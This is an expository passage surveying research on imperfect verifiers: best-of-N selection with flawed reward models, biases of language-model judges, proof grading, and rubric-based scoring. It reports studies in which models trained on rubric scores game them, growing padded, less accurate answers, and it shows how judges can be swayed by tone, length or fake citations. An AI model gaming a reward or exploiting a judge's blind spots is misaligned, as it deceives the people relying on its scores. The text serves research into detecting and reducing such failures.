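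Scoring errors do more damage when the system uses step scores to build an answer. It might draw several versions of the first step, keep the best one, draw several continuations of that, and so on. Every choice rules out the answers that began differently. If the system keeps a sound step 99% of the time, 61% of its 50-step solutions contain no bad step, compared with 22% if it keeps a sound step 97% of the time. A checker that is slightly less accurate on single steps can therefore be much worse at guiding a long solution.

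*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) proposes a remedy called VGB. It treats the possible partial answers as a tree, where moving down a branch adds to the answer and moving back up removes the latest addition. VGB moves through the tree at random, with probabilities that depend on the checker's scores and on the generator. If the scores fall after a bad step, it becomes more likely to go back and try something else.

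The paper proves that VGB is more robust to checker errors than standard methods, and reports better results on both artificial and real language tasks. But going back takes extra computation, and it helps only if later scores expose the earlier mistake, so it doesn't help when a wrong solution scores well at every step.

### Selection rules that expect errors

A system can also keep an imperfect reward model and rely less on its highest scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) start from the reward model's average squared error on the generator's candidates, ε². Choosing the best of N makes any candidate at most N times as likely as in a single draw, so the reward model's average squared error on the submitted candidate is at most Nε², and its average error is at most √N × ε. They prove that in the worst case the loss grows at about this rate.

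A reward model that scores candidates from 0 to 1, and is exactly right on 99% of them and completely wrong on the other 1%, has an ε of 0.1. With 100 candidates, the bound is then 1, which is the full range of the scale, so it guarantees nothing.

Their alternative, pessimistic selection, limits how much selection can raise any candidate's probability of being submitted, however large the pool. The user picks a number β that sets how cautious the method is. The system draws N candidates and finds the cutoff at which max(0, score − cutoff)/β averages 1 across them. It then draws new candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and submits the first one accepted.

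In the earlier example, correct candidates score 8, ordinary failures score 4, and the 1% of polished failures score 9. With a very large pool, pessimistic selection would give these results:

| β | Correct submissions |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 38% |

With β = 1 the cutoff is about 4.8, so a candidate that scores 9 is only 1.3 times as likely to be accepted as one that scores 8. That difference is too small for the rare polished failures to make up most of the selections. If β is too small, the rule turns into top-score selection, and if it is too large, the rule picks almost at random.

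Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, performance stays above a certain floor however large the pool gets, though it can still decline towards that floor. With the best β, the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε, while for best-of-N with the best N it shrinks only as ε^(2/3). But the best β depends on ε and on how well the generator covers good answers, and users seldom know either. In one GSM8K experiment with an OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell for several generators, while accuracy with pessimistic selection held steady.

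*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises this approach for guarding against the worst errors that a given ε allows. It proposes another form of pessimism, meant to adapt to the errors a particular reward model actually makes. This method also leaves the reward model unchanged.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach called hedging. One version, soft best-of-N, picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very large λ the top-scoring candidate always wins. In a large pool from the same example, the best λ gives 89% correct submissions, hardly more than the 88% from top-score selection with ten candidates. Exponential weights favour a score of 9 over a score of 8 more strongly than pessimistic selection does. A second version, best-of-Poisson,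 draws the number of candidates at random, so the user can adjust the strength of selection smoothly with one setting.

Khalaf and colleagues then tune the setting with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which looks for the point where true quality stops improving. They rely on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. It fails for a checker whose share of correct candidates at score rank u is u^10 − u^1,000 + u^100,000. The integral for top-score selection gives a success rate of 82% with 100 candidates, 18% with 10,000 and 99% with ten million. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that the share of correct candidates changes direction at most once.

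HedgeTune needs true scores as well as the reward model's, so somebody has to label a sample of candidates. With such a sample, a simple limit on the pool size may do just as well. In the experiment by Gui and colleagues, limiting the pool where the labelled half showed a problem raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over always choosing the best of 32. A soft rule based on ranks raised it by 0.68, and the difference between the two rules could be due to chance. On the six combinations with harmful top scores, both gained about 9 points. Those six account for practically all of the limit's average gain, so finding where the reward model fails mattered far more than the choice between the two rules.

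## What misleads a language-model judge?

A language-model judge gets its standards from a prompt, while a reward model gets them from training data. Developers can therefore use a general-purpose model to grade a new kind of task immediately, without collecting labelled examples, but they have little idea what besides the prompt affects its verdicts.

If a coat costs $40 after a 20% discount, its original price was $50, since 80% of 50 is 40. A common wrong answer is $48, from adding 20% of 40 to 40. A judge that makes the same mistake will approve $48, which is an error of ability. Another judge could work out $50 but still rate the wrong answer higher because of its length, tone or place in the prompt, which is an error of preference. Giving the judge the right answer mainly helps with errors of ability, and hiding or evening out differences in presentation helps only with errors of preference.

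### Four ways to ask for a verdict

In the simplest format, the judge grades each candidate on its own, with a score or a pass/fail, so it can reject the whole pool if every candidate is bad. But it has nothing to compare each candidate with, so a wrong answer of $48 with tidy working looks fine unless the judge redoes the sum.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. If their answers differ, such as $48 and $50 or $48 and $32, the disagreement is a sign that something needs checking, but the judge still has to pick one. Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, which is 190 for 20 candidates.

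A judge with a reference answer only has to check whether a candidate agrees with it, so the judge can catch wrong answers to problems it couldn't solve itself. But it will miss mistakes in the reference, and if it compares only final answers, it will pass a lucky guess. The bigger limitation is that a system choosing among candidates for a new problem seldom has a reference.

In a step-by-step critique, the judge examines each step before it grades. It might flag that the $48 solution calculated the 20% discount from the sale price instead of the original price. A person can check an objection like that quickly. But the judge still has to detect the false step, and a longer solution gives it more chances to flag a correct step by mistake.

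### Errors of ability

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges. One benchmark, JudgeBench, had 350 pairs of answers labelled by objective correctness. Guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o, the judge in many older studies, scored 66.7%.

On MT-Bench, where the labels record which chat answer people preferred, all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench after a correction for chance agreement. A developer who picks a judge for its agreement with human preferences could easily get one that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

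### Which biases have shrunk?

Researchers isolate a judge's biases by changing something about the answers or the prompt that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. The early findings come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which judges often agreed with people but also favoured answers based on their position, their length and whether the judge had written them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) added a statistical correction for length to a popular leaderboard. Much of the standard advice about judges is still based on models from that period.

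*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the same tests on two older judges and five from 2026 (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5). Each judge compared a better answer with a worse one, then compared them again after one change. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they get the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted that rate. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed beyond it.

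| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
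| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Position bias has shrunk the most, but some models in recent use still have it. Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.2 percentage points from half, DeepSeek V3.2's was 9 points and Qwen 3 8B's was 19. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges when given the same prompt repeatedly, so a developer who checked only for that kind of consistency would have thought it reliable.

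The bias has also reappeared in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text and costs about a thirty-seventh as much as an ordinary 2026 judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found that swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. Several were also easily swayed by a claim about what most people prefer. Such a claim changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 in two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6 in Qwen3.8-27B itself.

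Judges seem to react differently to a longer answer depending on whether the added text is filler or extra content. In the padding tests, both answers were correct but one was clearer. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the clearer answer 86% of the time, but only 72% when redundant sentences were added to the other answer. The 2026 judges hardly reacted to that change. Padding the clearer answer instead lowered their median accuracy from 97% to 85%, but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 95%. So judges have gone from favoring padding to disfavoring it, which is arguably an improvement because padding makes an answer less clear.

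Longer answers still do well in other settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the generator and the answer's position. This is a correlation, and longer answers may contain more of what a doctor needs. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler but rewarded completeness, while the other judges tended to favour length whatever the content. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. That is surprising because fuller answers are often better, and the result comes from a single judging prompt.

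The effect of invented citations on judges has also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers that had them, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 47% when the worse answer had one. The median 2026 judge penalised them, picking the better answer 67% of the time without a citation, 89% when the worse answer had one, and 31% when the better answer did. The penalty may be justified, because the sources didn't exist and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether judges penalise those too.

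Emotional tone had the largest effect, and newer judges are no better at ignoring it. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its conclusion, the median 2026 judge chose that answer 30% of the time instead of 97%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure fell only from 87% to 71%. An angry explanation of a sum is arguably worse than a calm one, though. Both answers were also correct, so the experiment doesn't show that judges would choose a calm wrong answer over an angry right one.

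It also doesn't test the common claim that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this tendency among the known biases but gives its size only as "variable".

Some failures are much cruder. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers kept their high scores even after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Judges have also given high scores to empty answers. A generator rarely produces such answers by accident, but a search guided by the judge's score could find them.

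### Does a judge favour its own model?

A judge may rank its own answers first because it favors them or because they are the best, so counting how often this happens doesn't establish bias. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each answer received from its own model with the average rank it received from the other seven judges.

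On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed the effect, from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though they didn't know who had written each answer. Hiding the names therefore doesn't prevent the effect, and when the researchers revealed them on 200 questions, it shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. It is still unclear who was right about the answers because the physicians' review was incomplete.

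Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using older open-weight models that never judged their own output. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the others. The usual method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, would have been badly misleading because it mixes bias with answer quality. It gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and roughly zero for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. After correcting for answer quality, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

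Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's answers as to other families' answers, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This statistical association doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

Other studies found no such favour. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families and found no significant effect after controlling for answer quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list. Judges that didn't know who had made each selection no longer favoured their own. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

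As with reward models, a judge's preference for its own model's answers distorts the ranking mainly when the candidates come from several models, because its own model then has an unfair advantage. A judge may also score its own answers higher or lower than other judges do, which can change how many pass a fixed threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own medical answers 0.67 points more out of 5 than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of their competitors.

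### When does asking more judges fail?

A panel of judges can't average out mistakes its members share, and judges from different companies share many. Lukassen and colleagues found that a change that flipped one 2026 judge's verdict also flipped a second judge's verdict 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict hadn't flipped. For emotional tone, the figures were 81% and 10%.

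Iyengar measured how this affects selection, using eight judges' verdicts on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and an answer was accepted if most calls approved it. At least six of the eight judges had accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, so a majority vote would usually accept those too. Going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on the size of the pool.

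The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the true accept rate t to the false accept rate f. Write t₁ and f₁ for the rates with one call, and tₖ and fₖ for the rates with a majority of k calls. Extra calls lower the ceiling when

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁,

that is, when voting raises wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Over all the MATH-500 answers, the factors for nine calls were 1.052 and 1.026, so the condition held, if only just. Task by task, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%.

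The results were different on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Making nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased acceptance of right answers by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Iyengar gives an example of how voting can backfire. A generator is right 40% of the time, and the judges always accept 90% of its right answers and never accept the other 10%. Of its wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and the judges accept these on three calls out of four. They accept the other 40% on one call in 20.

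| Judge calls per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 56% |
| 3 | 51% | 54% |
| 9 | 57% | 51% |
| Very many | 60% | 50% |

Voting makes a wrong answer with a 75% chance of acceptance almost certain to pass. It can also help right answers. If the judges instead accepted each right answer on 60% of calls, all of the right answers would pass a vote over a very large number of calls. The ceiling would then rise from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers would also pass.

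Extra judge calls also use budget that could go to generating more candidates. Iyengar counted a judge call as equal to one generated candidate and compared fixed rules with the best way to divide the same budget. Always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored only 0.1 points below it on MATH-500 but 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

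### Can judges find the false step in a proof?

A written proof can be fluent and almost entirely correct but still fail because of one step. Judges can now spot nonsense fairly well. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind a correct answer with gibberish, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked it in 35 of 100 cases, while the 2026 judges overlooked it in only 2 to 10. Real flaws are harder to spot because the steps around them make sense.

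The *Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), an early large resource for studying how well language models judge proofs, contains human grades for more than 5,000 model-written proofs. Several 2026 studies have since tested newer judges. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded, without giving the models a reference solution. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If only one in 20 of the generator's proofs were valid, a judge that accepted 88% of valid proofs and rejected 88% of flawed ones would still accept more flawed proofs than valid ones.

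Naik and colleagues read the flawed proofs that judges had accepted and described two typical failures. In one, the judge repeats a bad argument, such as an invalid combination of inequalities, and declares it sound. In the other, the judge fills in a missing argument and grades the proof as if the author had written it. The second failure is especially awkward because a judge that is better at mathematics can fill such gaps more easily.

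The wording of the prompt strongly affected the judges' verdicts. One strict step-by-step prompt led judges to reject many valid proofs, perhaps because they objected to gaps in individual steps that later parts of the proof resolved. This prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%.

Judges and human experts also grade university-level proofs differently. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that judges can identify a fatal error and still give generous partial credit for the rest, while human experts treat the proof as invalid. If the highest-scoring candidate is selected, a long proof with one fatal step may therefore beat a short valid one. *GTBench* (2026) compared a judge with experts on graph theory. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with two of the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64. Those experts' agreement with each other was only 0.52 to 0.57,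 so part of the disagreement is about how to grade, and better judges won't remove it.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference solution along with each proof. On 200 Olympiad proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass/fail decision 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of the cost. These figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are, because failing every proof would have scored 71.5%. Naik and colleagues had found smaller models up to ten points behind without a reference, and Grayzel suggests that having one leaves the judge with less to work out. The two studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

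Grayzel also compared two ways to combine three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs, about a third of which people had passed. By majority vote, the judges accepted 91% of the good proofs, and 74% of the proofs they accepted were good. When all three had to agree, they accepted 78% of the good proofs, and 86% of the proofs they accepted were good, so people had failed about one in seven of the proofs accepted unanimously.

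That share would be much larger with a weaker generator. The figures imply that the majority accepts about 16% of flawed proofs and the unanimous panel about 7%. If those rates held for a generator that writes a valid proof once in 20 tries, 23% of the proofs accepted by majority would be valid, and 37% of those accepted unanimously. Unanimity is the better rule for a large pool, where rejecting some valid proofs does little harm. But neither rule is nearly as reliable as a proof checker is for a formal proof.

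### Which remedies help?

Asking a judge to compare two answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for one position, but it can't supply information missing from the judge's verdicts. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked a different winner in each order for 55% of pairs, and averaging turned all of those pairs into ties. Random choice alone can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability q regardless of order gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%.

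For judges that rarely change their verdict when the candidates swap positions, judging each pair in both orders is a sensible precaution, but it doubles the number of calls. Kwok and colleagues use fewer calls by placing the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare the leaders with all the other candidates. With 20 candidates and 3 leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, against 190 for every pair in a single order.

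Finer scoring, repeated grading and combined criteria each bring a modest gain. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. It ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly with the coarsest scoring and 77.5% when they averaged over 20 possible marks. Grading 16 times instead of once raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75% to 76% for any one of them. Repetition helped because some of the judge's errors varied from call to call. This is much less true of errors on the MATH-500 answers that nearly every judge accepted.

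One of their cases shows where finer scores can matter. Two agents each had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other tested its query only on a database it had made itself. The judge's assessment mentioned this difference, but only in hedged terms such as "slightly cleaner". Such a mild doubt can be lost when the judge gives a single whole-number score.

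A critique before the grade helps only if the grade follows from it, which is also the problem with the partial credit in *QEDBENCH*. Naik and colleagues connect the two with a prompt that tells the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. This makes use of the judge's tendency to fill gaps. No single prompt was enough, however. Even the strictest caught only 108 of 140 errors, and prompts designed to catch errors rejected up to 37% of valid proofs. The final version used 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one benchmark from 75.5% to 85.2%. The different prompts made the judge look for different flaws, which repeating one prompt 12 times would probably not have done.

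Tools could help a judge with errors that reading alone can't settle. In the database case, a judge able to run commands could have compared the results of both new queries with those of the original. A judge with web search could look up a suspicious citation instead of guessing whether the source exists. The judge still has to decide what to check, and running the queries on one database shows only whether their results match on that database.

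## Do rubrics make judging more reliable or easier to satisfy without substance?

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with many small ones. Somebody, often a language model, writes a list of criteria for a task and assigns points to each. A judge then decides whether a candidate meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the available points that the candidate earns:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

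Each w is the number of points for a criterion, and each s is 1 if the judge thinks the candidate meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also deduct points for listed faults. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such scores to train models, and treats comparing an answer with a known solution as a rubric with a single criterion.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. One user's whole message is "My baby has a fever." The first two criteria for the answer are worth 5 points each. Under the first, the answer must recommend care with enough urgency without being alarmist, and the emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". Under the second, it must either ask for the missing details or explain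 what to do in each likely situation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 10,890-character answer to this message that, according to the judge, met neither criterion. A judge giving an overall grade might well reward such an answer for being thorough. Under the first criterion, an answer earns the 5 points only if it would give a worried parent clear advice about seeking care, regardless of how much other information it contains.

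### How well do judges apply the criteria?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with those of medical and science experts. The models' macro-F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which is about the level of agreement among human graders. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one.

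Cheaper judges vary a lot in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority verdict of those three models on 92% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched it on only 62% of the medical criteria, and nearly all its errors came from giving credit for criteria the answer hadn't met.

Asking a judge about one criterion at a time helps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that judging a whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list.

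A judge that can only read can't apply some criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) examines 42 pairs of answers on which two rubric systems both picked the wrong answer. In 18 pairs the preference was a matter of taste, and another 5 were probably mislabelled. In the other 19 the judge failed to apply a criterion, for example because it required a multi-step calculation or running code.

### A perfect score for a wrong report

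Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can give full marks to a bad candidate. In rubric mimicry, a candidate has the features a criterion describes but lacks the quality the criterion was meant to ensure. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

Suppose a farm tests a fertiliser on 8 plots, which yield 440 kg of wheat. Another 6 plots of the same size get no fertiliser and yield 300 kg. That is 55 kg per plot against 50, so the fertiliser raised the yield by 10%. A report compares the two totals instead and announces a rise of 47%. A judge marks it with this rubric:

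| Criterion | Points | Faulty report |
|---|---|---|
| States how much the yield changed | 4 | Met |
| Describes the control plots | 2 | Met |
| Discusses the limitations of the trial | 2 | Met |
| Cites sources | 2 | Met |

The faulty report scores 10 out of 10. A report with the right figure but no discussion of limitations scores 8.

Selection picks out such reports even if the generator had no access to the rubric. Suppose 60% of the generator's reports have the right figure. By chance, 5% of the reports with the right figure and 10% of those with the wrong one meet all four criteria, and the rest leave out the limitations. The system submits the highest-scoring report and breaks ties at random.

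| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Winner has the right figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 60% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 52% |
| 50 | 9.9 | 43% |

If right and wrong reports were equally likely to meet all the criteria, the winner's score would still climb towards 10, but the share of winners with the right figure would stay at 60%. Selection helps only if good candidates meet the criteria more often than bad ones, which is the t/f ratio from accept/reject selection again. Rubric designers usually assume that good candidates do, and the assumption is often right.

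### Evidence from selection

The strongest evidence for rubrics comes from software. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project's code and wrote a rubric for each issue. GPT-5 then used the rubric to choose among 16 patches without running them. With patches from Qwen3-Coder, the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 54.2% of issues, compared with 50.2% when GPT-5 judged the patches' correctness directly, without a rubric. A random pick would have passed on 39.6%, and at least one of the 16 patches passed on 65.6%.

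These rubrics also flagged some problems that the tests missed. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but got a low rubric score. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's flags as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% included criteria that were redundant or required one particular fix, so a strict rubric can reject good patches just as an overly specific test can.

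Rubrics have also worked well for judging mathematical proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader with a marking scheme and a reference solution chose among up to 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its choices received higher human marks than those of methods that compared the proofs with one another. The reference solution may account for part of that advantage.

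Both studies measured the winners by something other than the rubric. The results look even better in the selection experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, where two judges chose among 4 to 40 answers to science and medical questions. The generators never saw the rubrics, and the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. But a third judge measured that gain by marking the winners against the rubric. An answer that showed the right signs without the substance could therefore have done well both when it was chosen and when it was marked, and the faulty fertiliser report would have counted as a success.

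Direct tests of what rubrics reward give more reason for doubt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming an item from the rubric, without analysing it, raised the average score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same as the change from a harmless paraphrase. If the two effects are additive, an answer that named a rubric item but lost its key recommendation would score about six points higher. No training was involved, so choosing among finished answers by rubric score would favour the same changes.

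*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a similar test in which a rubric-guided judge chose between a concise, good answer and a worse one. The judge was generally less accurate when the worse answer was longer or had more formatting. Splitting a verdict into criteria therefore doesn't remove a judge's general biases, and a rubric that asks for unnecessary features can add to them.

### Evidence from training

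Training a model on rubric scores puts much more pressure on the rubric than choosing among a few dozen answers does. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, using a strong judge to score its answers. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

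One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to whether it had errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

A weak judge makes undeserved credit more common. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the medical criteria that the judge newly credited at each stage of training. When GPT-4o mini supplied the training scores, all three frontier models rejected 39% of these credits at the start and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, all three rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for a claim that the answer only implied, or for only mentioning the right topic.

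*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar split. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's case-by-case rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria that assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

The apparent damage depends on the task and the judge. In writing, training improved the answers by every measure in that paper. In science, two judges compared answers without seeing a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%, apparently because DeepSeek gave more weight to completeness. These studies usually measure "independent quality" by asking another language model.

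Rubrics don't always encourage padding. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment on instruction-following prompts with about seven expert-checked criteria each. The rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the answers became a third shorter. Because the same rubrics measured the improvement, the higher score doesn't prove that the answers were better.

The size of these declines doesn't carry over to selection, because training can make a model write answers four times as long, while selection can only choose from what the generator already writes. The ranking does carry over, so if the rubric scores a padded answer above a sound one, selection will favor the padded answer whenever the pool contains both.

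### Is the trouble in the criteria or in the adding up?

In an ordinary rubric, points for easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how they combine. After training with the usual sum, the model scored 26.0 on the physicians' separate criteria. It scored 34.9 after training in which a group of related criteria earned points only if the answer met all of them, and 36.7 when the judge instead read the whole list and gave one overall score. Halving the maximum answer length hardly helped. All these scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up points explains only part of the loss.

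Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared more remedies in *Eat Your Precision*, again by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. A judge without a rubric then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's answers, which averaged 2,432 characters.

| Training score | Wins against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
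| Two general criteria added, for accuracy and necessity | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier weights on criteria about faults | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| One overall preference | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Precision here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. If P is precision and R is the rubric score, the combined score is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

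The overall preference did almost as well as the combined score. Its prompt told the judge to consider the rubric, accuracy and necessity together, so this doesn't show that a judge needs no criteria. This result and the one for the single overall score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that a rubric may be more useful as a guide for the judge than as a list of points to add up. However, an overall score doesn't show which criterion decided the result.

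Adding precision also wouldn't correct the ranking in the fertiliser example. If the faulty report has 20 sentences and only the one with the 47% figure is wrong, its precision is 95% and its combined score is 0.97. The correct report, which omits its limitations, has perfect precision but a rubric score of 0.8, so its combined score is 0.89. Precision discourages padding, but one fatal mistake in a long report barely lowers it.

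### Which remedies help selection?

The simplest fix is to put the right answer into the criterion. In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with a version that names Ottawa. For the fertiliser trial, the criterion would be "States that the yield per plot rose by 10%". The faulty report then scores 6, and the correct report that omits limitations scores 8. But a correct report that met none of the other criteria would score only 4, less than the faulty one, so the system should also reject any report with the wrong figure, whatever its total.

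When nobody knows the answer to a new problem in advance, the judge needs a way to check a proposed answer, such as a program that recalculates the yield from the data. *ExecRubrics* (2026) explores this approach by turning written criteria into programs that can use tools. Such a criterion is a test and has the same limits as other tests, and whoever writes it still has to realise that the two groups have different numbers of plots.

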